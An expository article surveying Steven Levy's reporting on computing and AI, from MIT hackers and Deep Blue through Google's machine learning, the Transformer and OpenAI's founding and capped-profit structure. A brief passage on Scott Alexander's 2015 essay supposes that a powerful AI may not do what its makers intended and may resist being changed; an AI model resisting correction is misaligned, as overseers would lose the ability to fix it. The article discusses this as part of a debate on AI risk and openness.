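# Steven Levy's reporting on artificial intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic

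## Levy's career and his early writing on hackers, artificial life and Deep Blue

Steven Levy, born in Philadelphia in 1951, is an American journalist who has written about computers and the people who build them for more than forty years. He is editor at large at the technology magazine WIRED. He started out writing about rock music and sports. In late 1981, the magazine Rolling Stone asked him to write about computer hackers, then an obscure subculture of programmers. Levy later recalled in Bookforum that he had never touched a computer at the time. He thought of computers as depersonalizing machines that served war and surveillance, and he expected hackers to be recluses, a little like mad scientists. The article ran in 1982 and, according to his website, drew him into the world of technology. He joined Newsweek as a technology writer and senior editor in 1995, and has been on WIRED's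 staff since 2008. In 2014 he co-created Backchannel, a technology publication on the blogging platform Medium. WIRED absorbed Backchannel in 2017.

Levy has written about artificial intelligence (AI) since his first book, though the term has covered very different machines. Early AI programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Most of the systems he covers now come from machine learning, in which programs improve from data instead. These systems are usually neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, in which training on data determines the strength of each connection. Several companies he reports on have declared the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match or exceed people at any cognitive task.

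### The hackers of MIT

The Rolling Stone assignment grew into a book, *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (Levy, 1984), which begins in the winter of 1958–59 with the students of the Tech Model Railroad Club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One faction of the club painted model trains, while another, whose members called themselves hackers, cared about the relays and telephone switches under the table. In their slang, a "hack" was a project done at least partly for pleasure that showed style and technical skill.

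These students wanted to use computers, but they were kept away from MIT's main one, an IBM 704 that cost several million dollars and filled a room. Its users handed punched cards to an operator and waited hours or days for a printout. The hackers called the operators a priesthood. Then MIT received the TX-0, an experimental machine from a military laboratory. One person could sit at its console, run a program, see it fail and fix it on the spot. Students could use it when nobody else had booked it, usually in the middle of the night, and they rearranged their lives around those hours.

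AI enters the book in the spring of 1959, when John McCarthy, the mathematician who gave the field its name, taught MIT's first programming course open to freshmen. Most people at MIT found the idea of a smart computer ridiculous. McCarthy had begun a chess program, and a student named Alan Kotok took it over with some friends. In one of its first real games, the program was close to being checkmated and escaped by illegally jumping a pawn over another piece. Levy saw the project as the pattern for how AI got built at MIT. A professor such as McCarthy or Marvin Minsky would start something, or wonder aloud whether it was possible, and the hackers would do it if it interested them.

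The hackers issued no manifesto. Levy wrote their shared values down for them, under the name "Hacker Ethic", in six tenets:

1. Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach people how the world works, should be total. Levy called this the "Hands-On Imperative". People learn about a system by taking it apart, and anyone who finds a fault should be free to fix it. Club members extended the principle to other people's storerooms, where they helped themselves to parts after dark. Levy described their failure to see this as stealing as "a willful blindness".
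2. All information should be free. The TX-0 arrived with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and left them in a drawer by the console. Anyone could take a program out and improve it, and nobody had to write the same thing twice.
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralization. Bureaucracies hide behind arbitrary rules, in the hackers' view, and IBM was the worst of them, with its white shirts and its roped-off machines.
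4. Judge hackers by their work and ignore degrees, age, race and position. Peter Deutsch was twelve when he began correcting graduate students' code at the TX-0, and the hackers accepted him as an equal. Levy did not put this down to goodness of heart. They simply cared more about what a person could add to the state of hacking.
5. People can create art and beauty on a computer. The beauty lay mostly in economy. Programmers competed to write the shortest routine for converting binary numbers to decimal ones, and stuck at about fifty instructions until a quiet student named Jenson posted a version with forty-six.
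6. Computers can change people's lives for the better.

The last tenet has the least evidence behind it. Computers had clearly given the hackers' own lives purpose, and from this they assumed that everybody else would benefit too. Levy wrote as if he shared this hope, ending his chapter on the ethic by imagining it spreading through society "like a benevolent ripple".

Hacker culture at MIT lasted about two decades. By the 1970s its center was the AI Lab, which Minsky headed and where the hackers had written their own operating system. Richard Stallman, a programmer who had arrived in 1971, recalled in *The Road to GNU* (1983) that the system had no file protection, so anyone could repair any part of it. He also recalled that when a professor locked a terminal in his office, the hackers broke the door open and left a note. Strangers could use the computers as long as they kept out of the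 way.

This ended when businesses wanted to buy the Lisp machine, a personal computer the lab had developed to run large programs in LISP, McCarthy's programming language. Its inventor, Richard Greenblatt, planned a company that would grow slowly, take little outside investment and let people divide their time between the firm and the lab. Others on the project doubted that Greenblatt could run a business. They founded Symbolics with Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the lab, while Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI). Stallman accuses Symbolics of hiring away everyone it could and then forcing LMI's people out of MIT by alleging conflicts of interest. Machines broke and nobody fixed them. The professors and students who remained could not maintain the old software, so they bought commercial systems that came with license agreements.

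Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, disputes nearly all of this account. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he counted only four full-time recruits from the lab and one part-time. He argued that a hardware manufacturer needs capital, and that the same people would have left MIT if there had been a single company. The two men differ more on motive than on outcome. Stallman wrote that every hacker at the lab except him had joined one firm or the other. In a group that small, five hires by Symbolics plus the departures to LMI could have emptied the lab of its other hackers without anyone plotting to destroy it. In a later essay, *The Collapse of the Community*, Stallman also notes that nearly all the hackers' software depended on a line of computers that its manufacturer discontinued in the early 1980s.

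Levy's version draws a good deal on one side's account. *The End of Elder Days*, by the programmer Eric Raymond, names Stallman as one of Levy's main informants. The book's epilogue is about Stallman. In its opening, in O'Reilly's *The Last of the True Hackers*, he is thirty and his eyes are moist as he describes the decay of the ethic and calls himself the last true hacker. That prediction proved wrong, as Raymond noted with some pleasure. Stallman later started the Free Software Foundation, which produces programs that anyone may copy and change, and a large movement grew around the idea.

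The MIT story is only the first third of the book. The historian Thomas Haigh, introducing *Depictions of IT Work*, remarked that readers tend to take the six tenets and overlook the rest. The rest follows the ethic to California, first among hobbyists who built their own computers and then among game developers, and money plays a growing part. Levy's list of characters includes the young Bill Gates, who complained that hackers copied his software, and Ken Williams, who founded a games company "to make a killing and improve society", two aims that AI executives would later often combine.

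### Artificial life

Levy's 1992 book *Artificial Life* is about the study of life through computer programs and machines that reproduce, evolve or behave like living things, a field that stood well apart from the AI of the day. James Gleick, who wrote *Chaos*, called Levy "an ideal tour guide" to the field in a blurb that Penguin Random House prints with the 1993 paperback. The bolder researchers claimed that such programs could be more than useful models. They held that life is a process and not a kind of matter. On this view, a bacterium is alive because its molecules together maintain the cell, copy it and pass its variations on to the next generation. If that is all there is to being alive, then anything that can carry out the same process can be alive, and that might include a computer.

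Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked in tropical forests, ran the best-known test of the idea with a system called Tierra, which he first ran in 1990. Ray wrote a single self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and placed it in a block of memory. The program located its own beginning and end, reserved some free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy, which then received its own processor time. Tierra also introduced random errors, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. Ray set no other goal. Programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants, and those that could not copy themselves died out.

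Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favored them. Kinds of program that Ray had not written soon evolved. Some had only 45 instructions, too few to contain the copying routine. They reproduced by running a neighbor's routine, which made them parasites in a fairly strict sense, since they could not multiply without hosts. When they grew too common and hosts became scarce, their numbers fell. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

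The standard objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, and a simulated organism is a pattern of bits that somebody has chosen to describe in biological terms. Ray answered that Tierra did not simulate anything. A weather model represents rain that falls somewhere else, but a program in Tierra really copies itself, and the memory and processor time it competes for are really scarce. This seems right as a defense of the evolution in Tierra, which involves real inheritance, variation and selection. Whether evolution is enough for life is a separate question. Someone who thinks a living thing must also take in energy and use it to build and repair its own body can accept everything Ray said and still deny that the programs were alive.

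According to Levy's website, "world-class engineers" have told him they went into AI after reading the book. The engineers are not named, and an author's own site is weak evidence of his influence. The appeal is easy to understand, though, because Tierra produced working behavior that nobody had designed, at a time when most AI programs did what their programmers had specified.

### Deep Blue

The most famous AI program of the 1990s, IBM's Deep Blue, was also built on spelled-out rules, and it finished what Kotok and his friends had started. When they were working on their chess program, professors at other universities were publicly declaring that a computer would never beat a human at chess. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a rematch in New York. Levy wrote Newsweek's cover story ahead of the match, under the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". He wrote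 the headline himself, according to *Today, Those Aspects Seem To Loom Larger Than The Technological Achievement*, an Afflictor blog post on his later return to the subject. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account from the University of Alberta, cites the cover as an example of how the press cast Kasparov as the defender of mankind, and recalls that IBM had a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300.

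Deep Blue chose its moves by search. From the current position, it generated its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on down a branching tree. At the end of each branch, an evaluation function, a formula that turns a chess position into a number, scored the result. The program then worked back up the tree, assuming each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the highest score. A person looks at roughly one position a second, while Lake (1997), writing at the University of Alberta during the same month, put Deep Blue's rate at 200 million. Lake added that IBM had also improved the evaluation function and given the program more knowledge of chess. That knowledge came from people. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia fifteen months before, and Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997) reported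 that IBM's scientists had enlisted four grandmasters between the two matches.

Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov resigned the last game after about an hour. Lake was impressed but did not think the victory had brought anyone close to HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Levy returned to the match in a 2017 essay for Backchannel that focused less on the hardware than on what had happened to Kasparov. He placed the turning point in the second game. On the thirty-sixth move, he wrote, nearly every top chess program would have gone after Kasparov's exposed queen, but Deep Blue played a subtler and stronger move that looked like the choice of a wise human master. Kasparov said a few days later that the machine had "played like a god for one moment". He lost the game, suspected that a person had intervened, and became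 obsessed with obtaining the printouts that would show how the computer had chosen the move. IBM gave a small part of them to a third party and never shared the complete file.

According to Levy, IBM tricked Kasparov into underestimating the machine by playing down its abilities. This may have lost Kasparov the match. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* notes that the position in which he resigned the second game was possibly a draw. A draw there would have made the match 3–3 if every other game had ended the same way. Nobody can know whether they would have, and by Levy's account they would not, because Kasparov "was not the same player after Game Two".

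So Levy's lesson from Deep Blue was partly about manipulation. According to Afflictor, he contrasted the match with the work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which needed no such tactics when its program mastered the board game Go. The contrast is fair, but the technical difference between the machines matters at least as much. DeepMind's program relied on neural networks that had learned from games, and Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* recounts how that approach eclipsed Deep Blue's. People could therefore learn rather little about the AI that was coming from the contest headlined "The Brain's Last Stand".

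### From the hackers to the AI companies

Levy asked early on whether the hacker ethic could survive success. The Whole Earth Review (1985) published the transcript of a discussion he moderated on the ethic's future at a conference of 125 hackers. Thirty-six people spoke, some millionaires and some quite poor. The magazine's editors were convinced that the speakers still wanted to hold to the ethic, even though the business had become intensely commercial.

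Forty years later his view of the industry was darker, though he had not given up on it. In a 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, he recalled that in 1984 he got into Microsoft by calling to say he was coming. He talked to Steve Ballmer and then to Bill Gates, with no publicist in the room. Now, he said, the head of a four-person startup may have a PR firm that wants to sit in. He thought the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he used to talk to often, was "taking a dark turn". Haigh had a similar reaction when he returned to *Hackers*. It reminded him of Levy's later books about Google and Facebook, and of what he called the "disturbing mindset" of the people who run those companies.

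AI has put particular strain on the second tenet, that all information should be free. OpenAI began with a promise of openness that it did not keep for long. The large language models that it and its rivals build (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language) learn in part from books whose authors never agreed to this use. The hackers would have found it hard to object, but Levy does. He sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He abstained from the vote because he reports on both companies, but he told CJR that in the end "there has to be money passing hands". He said that if the companies can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, they should have some billions for the data.

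## Reporting on machine learning at Google and other large companies

At the end of 2010, WIRED published Levy's feature "The AI Revolution Is On". Braverman (2011), in *Artificial intelligence in 2011*, described its subject as the quiet increase in AI "happening all around us". The founders of the field had tried to reproduce human reasoning and failed, partly because nobody understood how the brain reasons. According to Afflictor's *The Fruits Of The AI Revolution Are Now All Around Us*, Levy argued that researchers abandoned this plan in the 1980s and let computers be "themselves". In practice, this meant using statistics to calculate the most likely answer from many past examples, which does not require a program to reason as a person would.

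This thesis has held up well. Soon afterwards, neural networks took over, a method that much of the field had dismissed. Their inventors had modeled them loosely on brain cells, but nobody put human reasoning into them by hand. They too learned from examples, and they needed far more of them than a person does.

### Inside Google

Google was already the largest user of this approach. Its search engine ranked web pages partly by counting the links to each one, much as scholars judge a paper by its citations. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had explained the method to Levy when he met them in October 1999. For *In the Plex* (2011), he spent two years inside the company, interviewed hundreds of current and former employees and sat in on meetings where executives approved or rejected products.

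Levy's reporting on Google depended on the company letting him in to watch and interview its people. He explained the terms in a 2011 talk at the Carnegie Council. Everything was on the record, but apart from a few WIRED articles agreed with Google, he could not publish any of it until his book came out. He also promised not to reveal products that were still unreleased by then. He thought Google let him in because it trusted his earlier coverage and because regulators were starting to see the company as a black box.

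The arrangement did not stop him from criticizing Google. He told the same audience that he had repeatedly asked how the company had failed to notice it was collecting data from people's Wi-Fi networks, and had never got an explanation. But in Lebkowsky and Levy's *Steven Levy, In the (Google)Plex*, a 2012 online conversation, he said new employees often stopped him on campus to tell him the book had helped them get through the hiring process. Since it was useful preparation for interviews, the book probably describes Google much as the company sees itself.

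Levy found that AI had been the goal of Google's founders from the start. In 2004 he asked them about the future of search, and Page answered that it would be "included in people's brains", eventually through an implant. Peter Norvig, the company's research director, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, thought a separate machine learning division would be ludicrous and wanted AI spread through the whole company.

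Translation was the clearest case of what this could do. Gizmodo printed the relevant part of the book. Google's first translation system, licensed from another company, turned a Korean fan's email into "The sliced raw fish shoes it wishes. Google green onion thing!" In 2004 Google hired Franz Och, a German computer scientist who worked on statistical translation. Older systems relied on experts who wrote down the rules of both languages. Och's system learned from two kinds of text:

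- Text in a single language gave it a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is.
- Pairs of documents that people had already translated, such as United Nations records, taught it which words and phrases correspond.

Researchers at IBM had developed the basic form of such a system, which looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where *f* is the foreign sentence. The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the paired texts. Suppose the French is "la maison bleue". "The house blue" and "the blue house" might match the French equally well, with a score of 0.2 each. If the language model gives the first a probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.01, the products are 0.00002 and 0.002, so the program picks "the blue house" without needing a rule about where English adjectives go.

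Google's advantage was its web index, which could find billions of documents, including obscure translations. Och told Levy that each doubling of the training data improved the system's results by half a percent, "so we just doubled it a bunch of times". At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much data, would improve results by only 5 percent, and few competitors could gather that much. *The machines do the translating* (Och, 2005) reported on Google's entry in that year's government-run translation evaluation. Och told Levy that the entry outscored all the others and did best on Arabic, although no one on the team spoke the language.

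Google also learned from its users. It ran a free telephone directory service partly to collect recordings of how people speak, and callers' reactions showed whether the program had understood them. One internal learning system used training sets that averaged 100 billion examples, while the largest set in a well-known public archive had 4 million. Levy saw the risks in one company knowing so much. Udi Manber, an executive in search, agreed when someone suggested to him that no single entity should have all the answers, and said the thought "scares the hell out of me".

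### Computers that write the news

Levy's 2012 feature "Can an Algorithm Write a Better News Story Than a Human Reporter?" covered Narrative Science, a company with much less data and a more old-fashioned method. It had grown out of a Northwestern University project that turned baseball statistics into game reports. According to Boing Boing (2013), the software first collected figures, such as every play in a game. It then used rules that engineers had written for each subject, such as that the team with more runs wins, to find an angle, such as a comeback, a rout or one player's remarkable day. It could identify the decisive play with a formula for the odds of victory. Finally, it wrote the story using templates and vocabulary supplied by trained journalists, whom the company called "meta-writers".

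Kristian Hammond, a founder of the company, estimated that computers would write more than 90 percent of news in 15 years, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012). Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism* adds that he expected a machine to win a Pulitzer Prize within five years. Hammond had made the 90 percent prediction before Levy's article. *News generated by computers* summarized his blog post about it on December 8, 2011, so the 15 years end in December 2026.

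The Pulitzer never came. The 90 percent is harder to judge, since the answer depends on what counts as news:

- **Newspapers.** Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. At papers with a circulation above 100,000 the share was 1.7 percent.
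- **All web pages.** Chavda and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English-language pages collected in July 2026. For pages published since the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022, the figure was 35 percent, according to a Japanese blog post about the study, kaztaira's *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査* (2026).
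- **New online articles.** Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported an estimate by Graphite, a marketing agency, that AI mainly wrote about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles, and that this share had been flat for more than a year.

The newspaper study comes closest to what most people mean by news, and it is a year old. Some of its authors work for Pangram, but a second detector agreed with Pangram on 88 percent of a test sample. Pangram detects patterns typical of large language models, so it may well miss stories generated from templates, which would count in Hammond's favor. Even a generous allowance for those stories would leave the total far below 90 percent.

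Hammond's better defense is that he expected computers to write what nobody would pay a reporter to write, such as an account of every Little League game or a report on one person's shares, rather than take over the existing newspaper. If each of these counts as a news story, computers could write 90 percent of the news without replacing a single journalist. But then the forecast would tell us very little about journalism, and anyone with enough server time could make it come true by generating more of these stories.

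He was right that data-rich subjects would be automated first. Weather articles had the highest AI scores in the newspaper study. But the technology that spread was language models, which generate likely text and can make facts up, whereas the Narrative Science programs he was selling took their facts from a database. Russell and colleagues checked articles that the detector had labeled AI-generated and found invented claims in 41 percent of them. Narrative Science moved away from news. Reiter (2021), in *Tableau buys Narrative Science*, reported that the software company Salesforce was buying it to make it part of Tableau, which makes tools for displaying business data.

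### Machine learning spreads through the industry

Levy had reported in *In the Plex* that Page was an enthusiastic follower of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that machine intelligence will surpass ours. At the end of 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on language understanding, and Levy interviewed him for WIRED the following spring. Kurzweil had long predicted that computers would match human intelligence in 2029.

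Deep Dream, the subject of a 2015 Backchannel article, showed how odd the insides of the new systems were. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, had taken a neural network that recognized objects in photographs and run the usual process in reverse. In training, the pictures stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections. Mordvintsev kept the connections fixed and changed the picture:

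1. Put a photograph through the network and choose one layer of its units.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the activity of that layer.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activity.
4. Repeat, usually at several image sizes.

If a cloud slightly activates units that respond to dogs, each round makes the cloud more doglike, until snouts and eyes appear all over the sky. Dogs turned up often because the training pictures included more than a hundred breeds. The images became popular as art, but the technique also belongs to interpretability, research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer.

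In 2016 Levy wrote about Google's attempt to retrain its ordinary engineers in machine learning, which put Norvig's idea of AI everywhere into practice. Some of the engineers spent six months working alongside specialists. The same year Apple's executives invited Levy in to answer the charge that their company had fallen behind. They told him that Siri had switched to neural networks for speech recognition in 2014, and that much of Apple's machine learning ran on the phone itself, which kept personal data out of its data centers. The briefing showed that Apple used machine learning widely, but not that it was keeping up, and in 2025 the company had to postpone a more capable Siri that it had already advertised.

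In 2017 Levy profiled Facebook's applied machine learning group, led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, which turned research into working parts of the service. His 2018 article on Amazon described a "flywheel", in which tools and data from one product improve the next. Amazon's recommendations, its Alexa voice assistant and the machine learning services it sold to other businesses all contributed to this process.

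*Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020) deals more with the harm such systems can do. Facebook's ranking software predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or share each post, gives each kind of response a weight and puts posts with high totals near the top. The total doesn't measure whether a post is true, and posts that make people angry can rank high because angry people comment. What Facebook called its integrity teams also used machine learning, to find fake accounts, hate speech and false stories. Their programs were helping to clean up problems created by the ranking software, from which the company earned its money.

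### The Transformer and its eight authors

Levy's 2024 history, "8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI", is about the origin of the Transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. Its inventors were working on translation, as Och had been. By 2017 the best translation programs were neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Training them was slow because each step had to wait for the one before, and information from early words tended to fade. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, replaced the word-by-word procedure with a network that compares all the words of a sentence with one another at once.

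For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would help to interpret the word, the key represents what information the word has to offer, and the value is that information. Training determines all of these numbers. The network combines them with this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of words. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

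In the sentence "The dog dropped the bone because it was tired", suppose the network only has to work out how much "it" should draw on "dog" and on "bone". This example uses d = 4 and a query for "it" of (1, 1, 1, 1). If the key for "dog" is (2, 1, 1, 0), its score is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. If the key for "bone" is (1, 0, 1, 0), its score is 2. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2 and 1. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each result by their sum, 10.11, to give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are (10, 0) for "dog" and (0, 10) for "bone", the weighted sum is (7.3, 2.7), so the network's new representation of "it" comes mostly from "dog".

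Without the division by √d, scores would grow with the length of the lists, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to a single word, which makes training difficult. The full design runs several of these comparisons in parallel, so one can track grammar while another tracks meaning. It also adds information about word order, which the formula leaves out. The main drawback is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

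The larger version trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test that measures overlap with human translations, more than two points above the previous best. The paper lists the eight researchers in random order, and a footnote describes what each one did. All eight had left Google by the time Levy told their story.

| Author | Part in the work | After leaving Google |
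|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing the older networks with attention | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani | Built the first models with Polosukhin | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first models with Vaswani | Co-founded NEAR, later a blockchain company |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled formula and the parallel comparisons | Co-founded Character.AI; returned to Google in 2024 |
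| Niki Parmar | Designed and tested many variants | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the initial code and tried new variants | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Rebuilt the software with Gomez | Joined OpenAI |
| Aidan Gomez | Rebuilt the software with Kaiser, as an intern | Co-founded Cohere |

Google was using a Transformer in its search engine by 2019, so the usual explanation that it failed to recognize the technology's value is too simple. It was much slower to offer the public a product built around one. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, developed a chatbot that Google would not release, and they left in 2021 to start their own company. Google had reasons to be cautious, since chatbots made things up and it had a hugely profitable search business to protect. When it hurriedly presented its chatbot Bard in February 2023, an error in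 an advertisement helped wipe about $100 billion off its parent company's market value in a day.

Google's caution explains Shazeer's departure better than some of the others. Polosukhin left in 2017, before anyone could have known how Google would handle the invention, and Uszkoreit wanted to work on medicine. Investors were also eager to fund anyone whose name was on the paper. Google had let the researchers publish the idea, so other companies could have used it even if all eight had stayed. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, was a Transformer.

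### Consciousness and AGI

The unreleased chatbot became LaMDA. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it for bias, announced that it was sentient. Google put him on leave and later fired him. Levy interviewed him within days of the announcement. Lemoine said that he considered LaMDA a person and that he had found it a lawyer at its request.

The conversations he offered were weak evidence for this. LaMDA had learned to continue dialogue from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often mention their feelings and fears, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. That is a good reason to disregard what a chatbot says about its inner life, but not proof that it has none. The question was still unresolved in 2026, when Levy wrote a column about machine consciousness.

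Predictions of when AGI will arrive have changed considerably during Levy's years of reporting. In early 2010 Alfred Spector, Google's head of research, told him that a general-purpose intelligence was "a long way off" and would probably not arrive during his career at the company. He was right about that, as he left in 2015. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave Levy a 50 percent chance of AGI within five to ten years. That range is imprecise, since even odds by 2030 is a much bolder claim than even odds by 2035, and neither date has arrived. Both dates are later than the one Kurzweil was already predicting when he joined Google.

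## Reporting on OpenAI from its founding to its restructuring

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, the company Levy had spent years reporting on. On December 11, 2015, the day they announced OpenAI, Backchannel published Levy's interview with co-chairs Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who headed the startup investor Y Combinator. The headline was "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over".

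### The argument for openness

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion committed by its backers, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years (OpenAI, 2015). Altman told Levy that the lab had no shareholders to enrich, so it could concentrate on what was best for humanity. Levy wrote that OpenAI "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free", in a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*. The founding statement was a little weaker and only "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish. Altman went further in the interview, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, which was close to the hacker ethic's principle that all information should be free.

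The founders acted out of a fear of concentrated power. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a few, and that many was probably better. He thought the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", as quoted in Toph's Notes.

Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used OpenAI's work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that humanity keeps bad people in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

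This answer assumes that defense is about as easy as attack. That may be true of hacking, where the defenders' AIs can find and fix the same weaknesses the attackers' AIs look for. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus. One person could release it, and a million well-meaning people with equally good AIs would still need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

Lashinsky (2015) thought AI deserved less worry. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, he put it on "the very long list" of his concerns, though he passed on a colleague's complaint that the project had plenty of big names from technology but no policymakers or consumer advocates.

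Six days after Levy's interview, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a more worried response on Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He quoted the interview at length and thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain. If anybody could control the first superintelligent AI, he wrote, that would already be better than we have a right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is to attract the best researchers and build a lead big enough to leave time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and erase that lead.

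Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month, leaving no time to correct mistakes. The other is that a powerful AI may not do what its makers meant and may resist being changed. He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. So far, progress has come in many steps, and the public has used each model for months before the next appeared. This supports the founders' view. But Alexander also feared that competition would leave the labs little room for caution, and that fear now looks justified.

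The founders took his argument more seriously than their public statements suggested. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's post, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered it in an email to the other founders. Willison (2024) quoted from the email after OpenAI released it during a legal fight with Musk. Sutskever conceded that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and he thought sharing the science was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." This exchange took place about three weeks after Altman had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

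### "What OpenAI Really Wants"

By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. Levy's feature "What OpenAI Really Wants" was the cover story of WIRED's October 2023 issue. He had known Altman for some time, and he spent many hours with him and his staff in San Francisco. Altman also toured the world that year to meet heads of government.

The feature included an inside account of how OpenAI discovered what language models could do. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had been trying to get neural networks to generate text. In one experiment he trained a network to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, though it had not been trained to do so. This suggested that a program could learn something about what a text means just by predicting it. The Algorithmic Bridge,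 a newsletter often critical of OpenAI, describes Levy's account of Radford's persistence and of Sutskever's immediate grasp of what the Transformer would make possible. The newsletter's writer felt he had never understood how deeply OpenAI's staff held their beliefs, and concluded that they lived in a bubble that critics could hardly reach.

Access reporting, which depends on a company letting the reporter in, does this kind of thing well. Levy's access also led to a less flattering observation. He wrote in a parenthesis that the "build AGI" part of OpenAI's mission seemed to excite its researchers more than the "make it safe" part, as many conversations in the office café would confirm.

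When the newsletter C_NCENTRATE asked him about this remark, he said that the staff were thinking about the consequences and putting a lot of effort into safety, but that the idea of superintelligence "gets their blood hot". He explained that OpenAI tested each model and then let many people use it to discover the remaining weaknesses, rather than trying to build perfect safeguards before a release. There was no guarantee that this would work. He also said that some people at OpenAI and other labs thought there was a non-trivial chance that AGI would wipe us out, "but have decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk".

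The important word is "unilaterally", because a researcher who accepts a 5 percent chance of extinction accepts it for eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no say. A test pilot who accepts the same chance of dying is mostly risking his own life. The usual defense, which every lab can make, is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it had better be people who worry about it. That could be true, but each lab that acts on it gives the others more reason to hurry.

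Levy's impression came from conversations in a café, and he gave no figure for how many people held this view. Later events support his impression, though. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several OpenAI employees had already left to found Anthropic.

Levy also pressed Altman on how OpenAI would know that it had reached AGI, and printed answers that Altman himself admitted were vague. The vagueness mattered because large sums of money already depended on the definition.

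### The capped-profit company

OpenAI was at first purely a nonprofit. When it had only 60 full-time researchers and engineers, it described them as working on its mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". But training large models cost far more than donors were giving, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and each investor's return was capped. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

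An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. If the share came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

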